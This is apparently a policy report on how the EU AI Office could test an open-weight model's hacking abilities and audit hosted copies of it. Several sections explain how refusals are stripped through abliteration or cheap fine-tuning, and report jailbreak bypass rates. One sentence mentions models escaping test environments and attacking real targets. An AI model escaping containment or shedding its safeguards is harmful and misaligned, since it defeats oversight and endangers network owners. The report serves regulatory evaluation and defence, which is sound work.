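| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between access and purpose | No express test | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
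| Employee-level access | One item in the list of possible access | A separate sentence, which adds that access is not limited to this level |
| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to disable it |
| Speed | "Timely and effective" access | Access without undue delay and within the decision's deadline |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

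The industry associations got a test for the scope of access, but a weaker one than they wanted. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, had proposed "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". Access can be appropriate without being necessary. For example, access to the weights would be appropriate for almost any evaluation, but unnecessary if an API would work equally well.

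The difference may matter little in court, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law and requires an authority to choose the least burdensome of the suitable measures available. The first recital of the Implementing Regulation gives proportionality as a reason for making the Commission specify the access it wants. The decision should therefore explain, for each form of access, why a narrower one would not be enough.

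The associations unsuccessfully asked the Commission to delete the phrase on employee-level access, and the new wording arguably makes the power wider. The change on logging is a modest concession, since a provider that only disables its logging can switch it back on when the evaluation ends.

The 21 days apply to preliminary findings, the provisional conclusions that the Commission sends a provider before it imposes a fine. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases. The deadline for giving access is separate, and the Regulation sets no minimum for it.

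### Independent experts

The Commission can evaluate a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts. The responsible unit has 36 people, so the Commission will probably need outside help for a model as large as the example. It can choose experts through a public call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, from the scientific panel, or through a procedure under the EU's financial rules.

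CCIA Europe objected to appointing evaluators from the panel, partly because the panel also issues alerts about systemic risks. Its claim that the Act does not give panel members the task of evaluating models is hard to reconcile with Article 92(2), which expressly allows their appointment. The concern about impartiality is more serious, because a member who had voted for an alert about the example model would, if appointed, be testing whether that alert was right. The Commission could easily avoid this by choosing someone else.

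When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider, any earlier appointment as an evaluator, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies the expert. The final text also requires each expert to declare their interests, a requirement Uuk had found missing from the draft. It does not include two other measures he wanted, publication of the declarations and a 12-month ban on experts joining a model provider afterwards.

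These rules cover only ties to providers, which leaves a gap for open-weight models. An expert might earn most of their income from an inference company that sells access to the example model, and that company may not be a provider of any model or system. The expert would then have a financial interest in the result, but the listed criteria would not cover it. The Commission should ask about such ties anyway.

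A provider may submit reasoned observations about an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if these observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. (The termination clause cites paragraph 4 of Article 3 for these observations, but the right to make them is in paragraph 5. This looks like a drafting slip.) The Commission may also end an appointment if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

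The AI Office is separately developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, which the European Commission describes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system is for evaluators that providers use to meet their own duties under Article 55. The Commission could apply the same criteria when appointing evaluators under Article 92, but a good score would not replace the checks for that appointment.

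### A decision for the example model

Suppose the example provider's reply to the information request shows that it tested the model's hacking abilities only with safeguards in place. The AI Office consults the Board and prepares a decision based on both legal grounds. Its stated purpose is to establish how much the model helps people break into computer networks, with and without its safeguards, and whether the provider has assessed this risk adequately.

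The Commission does not need to request the published weights, but its decision should identify them precisely, because a provider can replace the files in a repository without changing the model's name. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets both sides confirm that they mean the same version.

API access needs its own justification. It is necessary for testing the filters and hidden instructions that the provider uses in its own service, but would add little if the AI Office wanted to know only what a copy without safeguards can do. The decision could require the provider to switch off the usual limits and automatic suspensions on an API account and to supply at least 5,000 tokens per second. The logging clause would apply to this account but would have no purpose for tests on the AI Office's own machines, where the provider has nothing to log.

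The hardest choice is whether to request the unpublished version of the model from before safety training. The provider could object that the AI Office doesn't need it because it can remove the safeguards from the public weights itself. The AI Office could reply that removing safeguards sometimes damages a model's other abilities, so its own altered copy might make the model look less dangerous than it is. This reply is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the AI Office had first tested the public weights and could identify a specific doubt that remained. It could then request the earlier version in a second decision, or agree to test that version on the provider's premises to reduce the risk of a leak.

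The decision could cover the source code for the filters around the provider's API and for the software that runs the model there. Training code would be harder to justify, since the stated purpose concerns what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. The cautious option for infrastructure is to name only the servers behind the provider's own API and leave out the 400 independent endpoints.

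The deadline could be ten working days for the API account and longer for the source code, which the provider may need to prepare for secure inspection. The period starts on the working day after notification. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must weigh those reasons against any harm the delay would cause to the investigation.

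## Testing the public weights on the regulator's own machines

The AI Office can start testing an open-weight model before the Commission orders any access, because it can download the weights like anyone else. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), is already running Chinese models on its own secure computers. A spokesperson said the JRC had not asked the developers for special access or licences.

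The JRC's study also covers leading American and European systems and looks at their abilities, weaknesses and risks, but an official said safety and security were not its main focus. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. Neither body is responsible for checking whether a provider complies with the Act. The European Commission plans an EU evaluation capacity to support the AI Office, but expects it to be operational only in 2027.

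Testing closed models takes more negotiation. ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, after a process that began in spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

### What weights add to an ordinary API

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal values and fine-tune it on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change all the internal values and retrain the model however they like. An ordinary API gives black-box access, sometimes with a few grey-box features. Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access, because they run every step of the calculation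 themselves.

Evaluators can test capabilities through an API, but they are subject to the provider's rate limits, filters and choice of version. With their own copy, they can repeat a test months later on the same model.

Evaluators who have the weights can also measure rare behaviour more efficiently. For each new token, a language model calculates a probability for every token it could produce, and the serving software picks one. Many APIs return only the chosen token. Suppose that the example model helps with a certain attack once in a thousand attempts. An evaluator who asks a thousand times has a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of never seeing it help. With the weights, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a given harmful answer in one pass, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The result applies to one exact wording, so it understates the chance of getting harmful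 help in some form, but it helps evaluators find the requests that most need further testing.

Activations are the intermediate values that a model calculates between input and output. Evaluators can record them for thousands of inputs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether, for example, the model represents its input as a test. They can also alter the activations to see whether the model stops refusing a request. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had missed. A probe can mislead, however, because it may have learned to recognise a feature of the wording unrelated to testing. A regulator should follow up a probe's result with further tests and not base a finding on it alone.

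Fine-tuning requires access to the weights because it changes them. The training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors, then adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Some providers offer fine-tuning through an API, but they can screen the training data and refuse a job. No provider can refuse a job that evaluators run on their own machines, and the same is true when someone fine-tunes the model to misuse it.

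### How other governments have tested open-weight models

The best-documented precedent is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Z.ai is the name Zhipu uses outside China. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did not use Z.ai's API or any independent host, and warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. It tested DeepSeek's models the same way.

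CAISI ran a version of the model compressed from 16 to 8 bits per parameter, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. It applied Z.ai's recommended settings and then reproduced two of the developer's published scores, one on science questions and one on mathematics. This check matters because an error in the evaluator's set-up can make a model look weak. CAISI's scores on mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends.

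CAISI tested hacking ability with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to build an exploit, a program that uses a vulnerability to attack a computer, and scores points for each stage it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, scored 57.2 per cent with its outer filters switched off.

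In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals). But it never refused when asked to develop exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no criminal purpose. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on misuse, since users can remove the refusals. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, so its method would answer only part of the AI Office's question about the example model.

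Testing a model before its weights are public can limit which tests evaluators run. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published their evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only a selection of tests because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup".

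Those tests still produced useful results. In a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results show that the model can attack small, poorly protected networks, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

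The small selection of tests left the overall estimate less certain. The institutes compare models on a common scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time. The institutes estimated most models' ability from several benchmarks but Kimi K3's from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate for Kimi K3 had a larger margin of error.

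The two reports also give different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2: 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own assessment and 24 per cent in the joint one. Z.ai's figure is 24.4 per cent. The gap is too small to change any of the conclusions, but a provider facing a fine would ask about it. The AI Office should therefore record its software, settings and number of attempts in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

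CAISI's newer assessment, published on 17 September, covers the successor model GLM-5.3, which the House committees singled out for its hacking ability. Z.ai had put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, so CAISI could have run its own copy again. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) mention that assessment in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and add their own tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that the release was reckless.

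Other evidence supports their account of the model's abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3, which also counts partial progress, is 54.4 per cent, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. An evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

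Such comparisons would also let the AI Office check any claim by the example provider that its model is too far behind the leaders to pose systemic risk. Estimates of the lag for open-weight models vary with the model and the tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months across all abilities for a model tested in April. UK AISI puts GLM-5.2, released in June, four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. A provider could truthfully cite its model's overall lag even if the model was much closer to the frontier in the area that worries the regulator.

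### Estimating what a determined user could obtain

An evaluation of the released version measures what an ordinary user gets, but a determined user can change the weights. The AI Office should therefore change them too and measure the result. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify.

A model's refusals are cheap to remove. In abliteration, someone compares the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance has a similar effect. According to Vonk's account of Anthropic's analysis, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, roughly in line with the few thousand dollars the House committees mention.

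The compute formula from the earlier steps shows why the cost is so low. Suppose that 10 million tokens of examples are enough to remove the example model's refusals:

6 × (60 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18

Eight of the chips described earlier, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could do this in about 19 minutes. Even if the job took twenty times as long in practice, it would fit into a working day. Most of the cost would come from preparing the examples and from failed attempts.

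Removing a model's refusals makes its existing abilities available. In a worst-case study, researchers also train the model to be better at the dangerous task. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025, before the company released its gpt-oss open-weight models (the study is cited by Charnock and colleagues). They trained the model on biological threat tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges, then compared it with other models. The altered model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had placed below its own "High" risk threshold in both areas. This result helped justify the release. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison with o3 would offer little reassurance in late 2026, when public models are far more capable.

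Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports a more recent case of a developer worrying about its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding vulnerabilities than planned and the company wanted to harden it first. It published them two weeks later. The four hacking and coding scores that Cornelißen quotes from Z.ai's documentation measure the model's ability, not whether the hardening survives fine-tuning. Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques and without changing the weights.

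The AI Office could ask the example provider under Article 91 whether it ran a worst-case study, and then run its own. It should fix the attacker's budget in advance, since any model becomes more dangerous with enough training. One test might allow €5,000, roughly what a small criminal group could spend on a trial, and another might allow €500,000. The results would be lower bounds on how dangerous an attacker could make the model, because a more skilled attacker might get further with the same money.

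The AI Office should keep any copy without safeguards from leaking. Others can make such a copy themselves, but a leak would make it easier to get. The test machines should also have no route to the internet. This summer's escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a model given hacking tasks may attack real targets if it can reach them.

### Hardware and cost for the example model

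The example model's weights take up 800 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 1.6 TB at 16. Nvidia's H200, one of the chips that CAISI used, has 141 GB of memory:

- 8 bits: 800 / 141 = 5.7, so at least six chips
- 16 bits: 1,600 / 141 = 11.3, so at least twelve chips

Suppliers usually rent these chips in servers of eight. One server has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves 328 GB of working memory after the 8-bit version is loaded. The 16-bit version needs two servers, or one with newer chips such as the B300, which have about twice as much memory.

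The server's working memory limits how many attempts can run at once, because it must hold intermediate values for all the text in each attempt. If the example model needs 100 kilobytes per token, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes up 2 GB, and the server has room for about 160 attempts. The test plan in the access decision required 2 billion tokens. To finish in two weeks, the server would have to process about 1,650 tokens per second, or about ten per second for each attempt. That is realistic for a server of this kind, though the AI Office should allow some time for failed runs.

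Running eight chips for two weeks takes 2,688 chip-hours. Rental prices vary by supplier and contract length, but at an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the test would cost $10,752. Running the 16-bit version on two servers would double that. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most outside evaluations, which would also double the cost. Even with both changes, the AI Office would probably spend more on salaries than on hardware.

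Retraining all the weights takes much more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights and the records that training keeps about each one. The example model would need 12.8 TB, which requires at least 91 H200 chips. Evaluators can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. An adapter with 4 billion parameters would need about 64 GB on top of the 800 GB for the original weights, which may fit on a single server. An adapter is normally enough to remove refusals, but a worst-case study with a large budget might need more.

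Compression can further reduce the hardware needed. Cornelißen gives a minimum of 217 GB of memory for GLM-5.3, within reach of a well-funded hobbyist. Minimum figures like this usually assume strong compression, which can weaken a model, so the AI Office should not rely on tests of a heavily compressed copy to conclude that a model is harmless. It might still test one to learn what people with modest equipment can do with the model.

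### What the download lacks

Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, and combine the two into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest that the levels correspond to the Code of Practice's standards of "appropriate" access. The levels have no legal force. One co-author works for the advocacy group Pour Demain.

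A regulator that only downloads the weights does not fit any of these levels. It has nearly all the model access of AL3, but it may have less information than AL1 includes, depending on what the provider has published. The access decision and the information request can supply different parts of what is missing.

| Missing from the download | What it would help to establish | How the Commission can obtain it |
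|---|---|---|
| Version from before safety training | The model's full abilities, without damage from removing safeguards | Internal access, as for the provider's employees |
| Training data | Whether it included attack code, and what the provider filtered out | Information request; perhaps access to search the data |
| Training code | How the provider carried out the safety training | Source code access |
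| Internal test results | What the provider knew before release | Information request |
| Filters and system prompts on the provider's service | How well that service resists misuse | API access, source code access and inspection of the system state |
| Usage and incident records | Known misuse on the provider's own service, and the provider's response | Information request |

The internal test results are probably the most valuable item for judging compliance. A provider can truthfully report a low score but leave out that it made only one attempt per task or tested only with safeguards in place. Charnock and colleagues therefore include full reports and transcripts in the highest level of disclosure. The AI Office could compare these with its own results on the public weights. If its evaluators easily found an ability that the provider reported as absent, it would have good reason to ask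 how the provider tested for it.

### Do public weights make a demand on the provider unnecessary?

The example provider could object that an access decision is disproportionate, because the Commission can download everything it needs without burdening the provider. The objection is sound if the Commission demands the published weights, or an API account that it would use only to measure the bare model.

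Whether it succeeds against other demands depends mainly on the purpose stated in the decision. If the Commission wants to know only how much the released model helps hackers, its own tests may well be enough. In its decision on the example model, the Commission also asks whether the provider assessed this risk adequately. It cannot determine that by testing the weights, because the answer depends on what the provider did and knew before the release.

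The wording of Article 92 gives the provider only limited help. The compliance ground requires that the information gathered under Article 91 be insufficient, and does not mention what the AI Office could learn by testing a public copy. A court would probably still consider the option of such tests when judging proportionality. If the AI Office had demanded deep access without first testing the freely downloadable weights, it would have trouble explaining why a less intrusive step would not have been enough.

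The provider might also dispute the results by arguing that the Commission ran the model badly. The AI Office can prevent much of this by first reproducing some of the provider's published scores, as CAISI did. It could also send the provider its settings for comment during the structured dialogue, while keeping the test tasks secret. If the provider insists that the download is sufficient but declines to say how to run the model properly, its objection would be weaker.

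The licence may also cause a problem. Cornelißen notes that GLM-5.3 does not use the MIT licence, a standard licence with very few conditions. If a model's licence forbade users to remove safeguards, the provider could claim that the AI Office's altered copy breached the terms. The claim would look weak against a public authority investigating a danger to the public, but the AI Office should read the licence before it starts. It would have a stronger legal position if its access decision expressly covered modifying the weights.

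For the example model, the download tests could raise the specific doubt that would justify requesting the version from before safety training. Suppose the released model solves 25 per cent of the hacking tasks it attempts, while the copy without safeguards attempts every task but solves only 18 per cent. The lower score might mean the tasks the released model refused were harder, or that removing the safeguards damaged the model. The AI Office can check the first explanation itself by comparing the two copies on the tasks both attempted. If the altered copy does worse on those too, the AI Office has good grounds for the request.

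## Finding out whether hosted copies behave differently

The AI Office tests a copy of the example model on its own machines, but customers of an independent host use that host's copy, which the host may have compressed, retrained or surrounded with other software. Even two hosts that load identical files can give customers different answers. Before the AI Office applies its results to the 400 independent endpoints, it needs to know how closely those endpoints match its own copy.

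### What a host can change

| Change | Effect | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | Small errors in the calculation, which may weaken long or difficult answers | Little, unless the host advertises the precision |
| Chat template | Changes how the software lays out the conversation for the model | Broken answers or failed tool use, but not the cause |
| System prompt | Adds hidden instructions, such as topics to refuse | Changes in style and refusals; the wording only if the model repeats it |
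| Sampling settings | Make answers more varied or more repetitive | A pattern across many answers |
| Limits on length or reasoning | Cut answers off or shorten the model's reasoning | Usually visible in the answers and token counts |
| Filters | Block requests or answers | Blocked requests, which may look like refusals by the model |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run programs | Visible if the host documents them or the answers show their use |
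| Fine-tuning | Changes the weights and possibly removes refusals | A difference in behaviour, but not the cause |

Serving software can also change a model's outputs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) showed this by running five open-weight models on five serving programs while holding everything else fixed.

A chat template is a small program, published with the weights, that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, a widely used serving program. The engineer sent 4,000 requests, some of which should lead the model to make a tool call, a structured request to use another program. Moonshot's own API produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM copy produced 218. In most of the failures, vLLM had left out the marker that tells the model to start its answer, so the model continued the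 conversation as plain text. After Moonshot corrected the template, the vLLM copy produced about 1,000 valid calls.

Asking the model what it is does not help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5 per cent of the time. A system prompt could usually make other companies' models claim to be Meta's Llama.

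### What comparisons of hosts have found

Moonshot publishes a comparison of the companies that serve its models. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked whether the host's copy made tool calls on the same requests as the official API. It combined two measures into an F1 score. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official API's calls that the host's copy also made:

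F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When Moonshot ran the official API for Kimi K2 Thinking several times, its average score was only 76 per cent, because the model's answers vary at random. Moonshot therefore accepted any score above 73 per cent. In November 2025, two of 11 outside hosts scored below that, at 72.2 and 68.1 per cent. For an older Kimi model, where the threshold was 80 per cent, two of 12 failed, one with a score of 50.6 per cent.

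Moonshot also measured the share of tool calls that had the correct format, which ranged from 83 to 100 per cent among the outside hosts for Kimi K2 Thinking. Groq's calls for the older model all had the correct format, but its F1 score was 69.5 per cent, so a host can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits when other hosts look unreliable. But it has published its test program and half of the test requests, so others can check much of the work.

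Several groups have compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that six hosts scored 93.3 per cent on a mathematics exam, Microsoft Azure scored 80 per cent, and CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models, scored 36.7 per cent. Azure's old serving software had ignored the requested level of reasoning and run every request at the medium level. Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure also scored 93.3 per cent.

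The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares hosts with its own copy of the official weights. It tests tool use, hard reasoning and recall from long documents, and expresses each host's combined score as a percentage of that copy's score. In *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which uses data from autumn 2026, 15 hosts scored between 78 per cent (Google Vertex) and 104 per cent (Amazon Bedrock). In the company's earlier snapshot, *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern*, scores ranged from 70 to 101 per cent. The company changed its test slightly between the two, so improvements by the hosts may explain only part of the shift.

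On tool use, some gpt-oss hosts scored 22 per cent when the reference scored 37. Some gaps have simple causes. For example, the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits on answer length scored half the reference or less on hard reasoning, because they cut the model off before it had finished. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* gives each score a 95 per cent confidence interval, so a host that scores slightly above or below the reference's 100 may not differ from it.

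Failed requests can also distort a comparison. DeepInfra's gpt-oss endpoint reached 98 per cent of the reference's accuracy but failed 31.6 per cent of requests in the company's speed tests. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* found differences between hosts for every open model it tested on a set of science questions, but it counted failed requests as wrong answers, so its scores partly measure reliability. The AI Office should record errors separately from refusals so that it doesn't mistake a server failure for a model declining to answer.

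Epoch AI also found that hosts served a newer model noticeably less well than an established one. Evaluators who test hosts in the first weeks after a model's release may therefore find faults that would disappear on their own.

These studies measure useful abilities and provide little evidence about hacking or refusals. Most of the faults they found make a model look weaker than it is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did include two sets of harmful requests in its tests of "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. Some resellers' answers, including some sold as GPT-5's, differed measurably from those of the official models.

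### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only the text an endpoint returns. For the example model, it would work as follows:

1. The AI Office chooses 25 prompts and fixes the sampling settings and the maximum length of an answer.
2. It collects ten answers to each prompt from its reference copy and ten from the endpoint.
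3. It compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. It calculates the distance between the two groups: average matches within the reference group + average matches within the endpoint group − 2 × average matches between the groups.
5. It shuffles the answers between the groups at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times.
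6. It flags the endpoint if very few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one.

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match at 12, and a reference answer matches an endpoint answer at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the endpoint ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.003, which means that two copies that behaved identically would produce a distance at least this large about three times in a thousand.

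In simulations, this test detected compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated) with a median power of 77.4 per cent. Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference, so the test would typically miss almost a quarter of such changes. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024. They compared each endpoint with a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference and flagged the 11 that differed from both. One company's copy of a small Llama model differed from the reference about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The authors state that they shared nothing about the work with any of the hosts before publication.

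#### False alarms

If the AI Office flags every endpoint with a p-value below 0.05, it will wrongly flag one in 20 unaltered endpoints. Among 30 unaltered endpoints, it should expect 1.5 false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 79 per cent (1 − 0.95^30). The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

- 30 endpoints: 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017
- 400 endpoints: 0.05 / 400 = 0.000125

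This stricter threshold keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but it also misses more real changes. With 400 endpoints, the AI Office would need about 8,000 shuffles per endpoint, because 1,000 cannot produce a small enough p-value. It could reduce the work by screening endpoints at 0.05, then retesting only the flagged ones at a stricter threshold with new prompts and answers.

Neither approach helps if the reference is wrong. An honest host may use a different temperature (a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens) or a penalty on repeated words, and a test against a single reference may flag it every time. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by comparing an endpoint with a range of legitimate configurations. Their test runs each returned answer through the reference model and calculates how surprising it is:

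z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here s is each token's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the token was under the reference model. H is the average surprisal under the model's predictions at that point, and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. The test first finds the temperature that best fits all the answers together, which accounts for most differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still have z above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate configurations normally produce.

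The test by Mei and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9 per cent on 26 honest endpoints. In 13 of the 16 combinations they tried, it had at least a 69 per cent chance, with 200 requests, of detecting a host that secretly sent one request in ten to another model. Their adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues had no power in this comparison once they set its threshold to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings. The method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also had no power. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the legitimate configurations, their own test wrongly flagged the model developer's endpoint in 27 per cent of short-answer audits.

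The new test almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous release when answers were long. When answers were short, endpoints with weights compressed to 4 bits passed nearly every audit. In 79 to 99 per cent of audits, the test flagged a host that served the right model but added its own system prompt.

That last result might be useful to the AI Office. Mei and colleagues were looking for hosts that cheat customers, so a system prompt was a nuisance to them, but a regulator interested in hacking would want to know whether the prompt changes what the model refuses. The AI Office must therefore decide in advance which differences count as material. For instance, it could count an endpoint as materially altered if the endpoint's refusal rate on hacking requests is at least ten percentage points lower than the reference's, or its success rate on hacking tasks is at least five points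 higher.

A general statistical test cannot measure either quantity, so the AI Office also needs to run a short hacking test at each endpoint. With 100 tasks, ten attempts each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, this takes 20 million tokens, a hundredth of the full test plan. For agents, the choice of tools may also help reveal differences between copies. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model calls in set situations, because tests based on text can wrongly flag an honest host. In its experiments, this method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions.

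#### Changes over time

A host can change its software the day after a test. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They sent each endpoint a single letter and recorded the probabilities it reported for the first token of its answer. This can reveal a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, and a year of hourly checks on one endpoint would cost about 14 cents at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. They found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes.

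Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, reported these probabilities. At that rate, the method would cover about 92 of the example model's 400 endpoints. For the rest, the AI Office could use the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which the model has two almost equally likely first tokens, so even a slight change to the model shifts how often each appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

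### How many endpoints to check

Suppose that 10 per cent of the example model's endpoints, or 40 of the 400, are materially altered. If the AI Office picks 30 at random and its test always detects an alteration, the chance that it misses all 40 is:

0.9^30 = 0.042

That is about 4 per cent. (The exact figure is slightly lower, 3.7 per cent, because the AI Office does not pick the same endpoint twice.)

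If none of the 30 turns out to be altered, the AI Office can calculate how common alterations might still be. The 95 per cent upper bound is the share p at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 0.095

The AI Office could then report that probably no more than about 10 per cent of the endpoints are altered, but not that none are, because its result would be roughly consistent with up to 40 altered endpoints. To rule out even eight altered endpoints (2 per cent), it would have to check about 125.

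An imperfect test weakens these conclusions. If the test detects only 70 per cent of alterations, the chance of finding none of the 40 rises to 11 per cent (0.93^30), and the upper bound after a clean sample rises to 14 per cent. If the AI Office finds two altered endpoints among the 30, its best estimate of the altered share is 7 per cent, but the true share could be from about 1 to 22 per cent.

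The calculation also treats every endpoint as equally important and independent of the others. But one company may run ten endpoints with the same software, so a single decision could alter all ten, and one busy endpoint may serve more people than 100 quiet ones. The AI Office should test all the largest endpoints it can identify and a random sample of the others, with a limit on how many it takes from any one company. It would have to report the two groups separately or weight them when estimating an overall share.

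The sample excludes private deployments, such as a bank running the example model on its internal network. They are not on the list of 400, so they cannot be selected however large the sample is. The AI Office also cannot assume that private copies resemble public ones. A commercial host has customers who notice faults and a reputation to protect, whereas someone who removed the model's refusals to attack networks has good reason to keep the copy private. Even if the AI Office finds no problems in public endpoints, it therefore cannot put an upper limit on the number of dangerous private copies.

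### What ordinary customer access cannot establish

As a customer, the AI Office can find out whether an endpoint answers differently from the reference, refuses fewer requests, cuts answers short or changes over time, but it usually cannot find out why. As with the provider's own API, a refusal may not come from the model itself. Answers that seem slightly worse than the reference's may result from compression or a software fault. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish compressed models' answers from those of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

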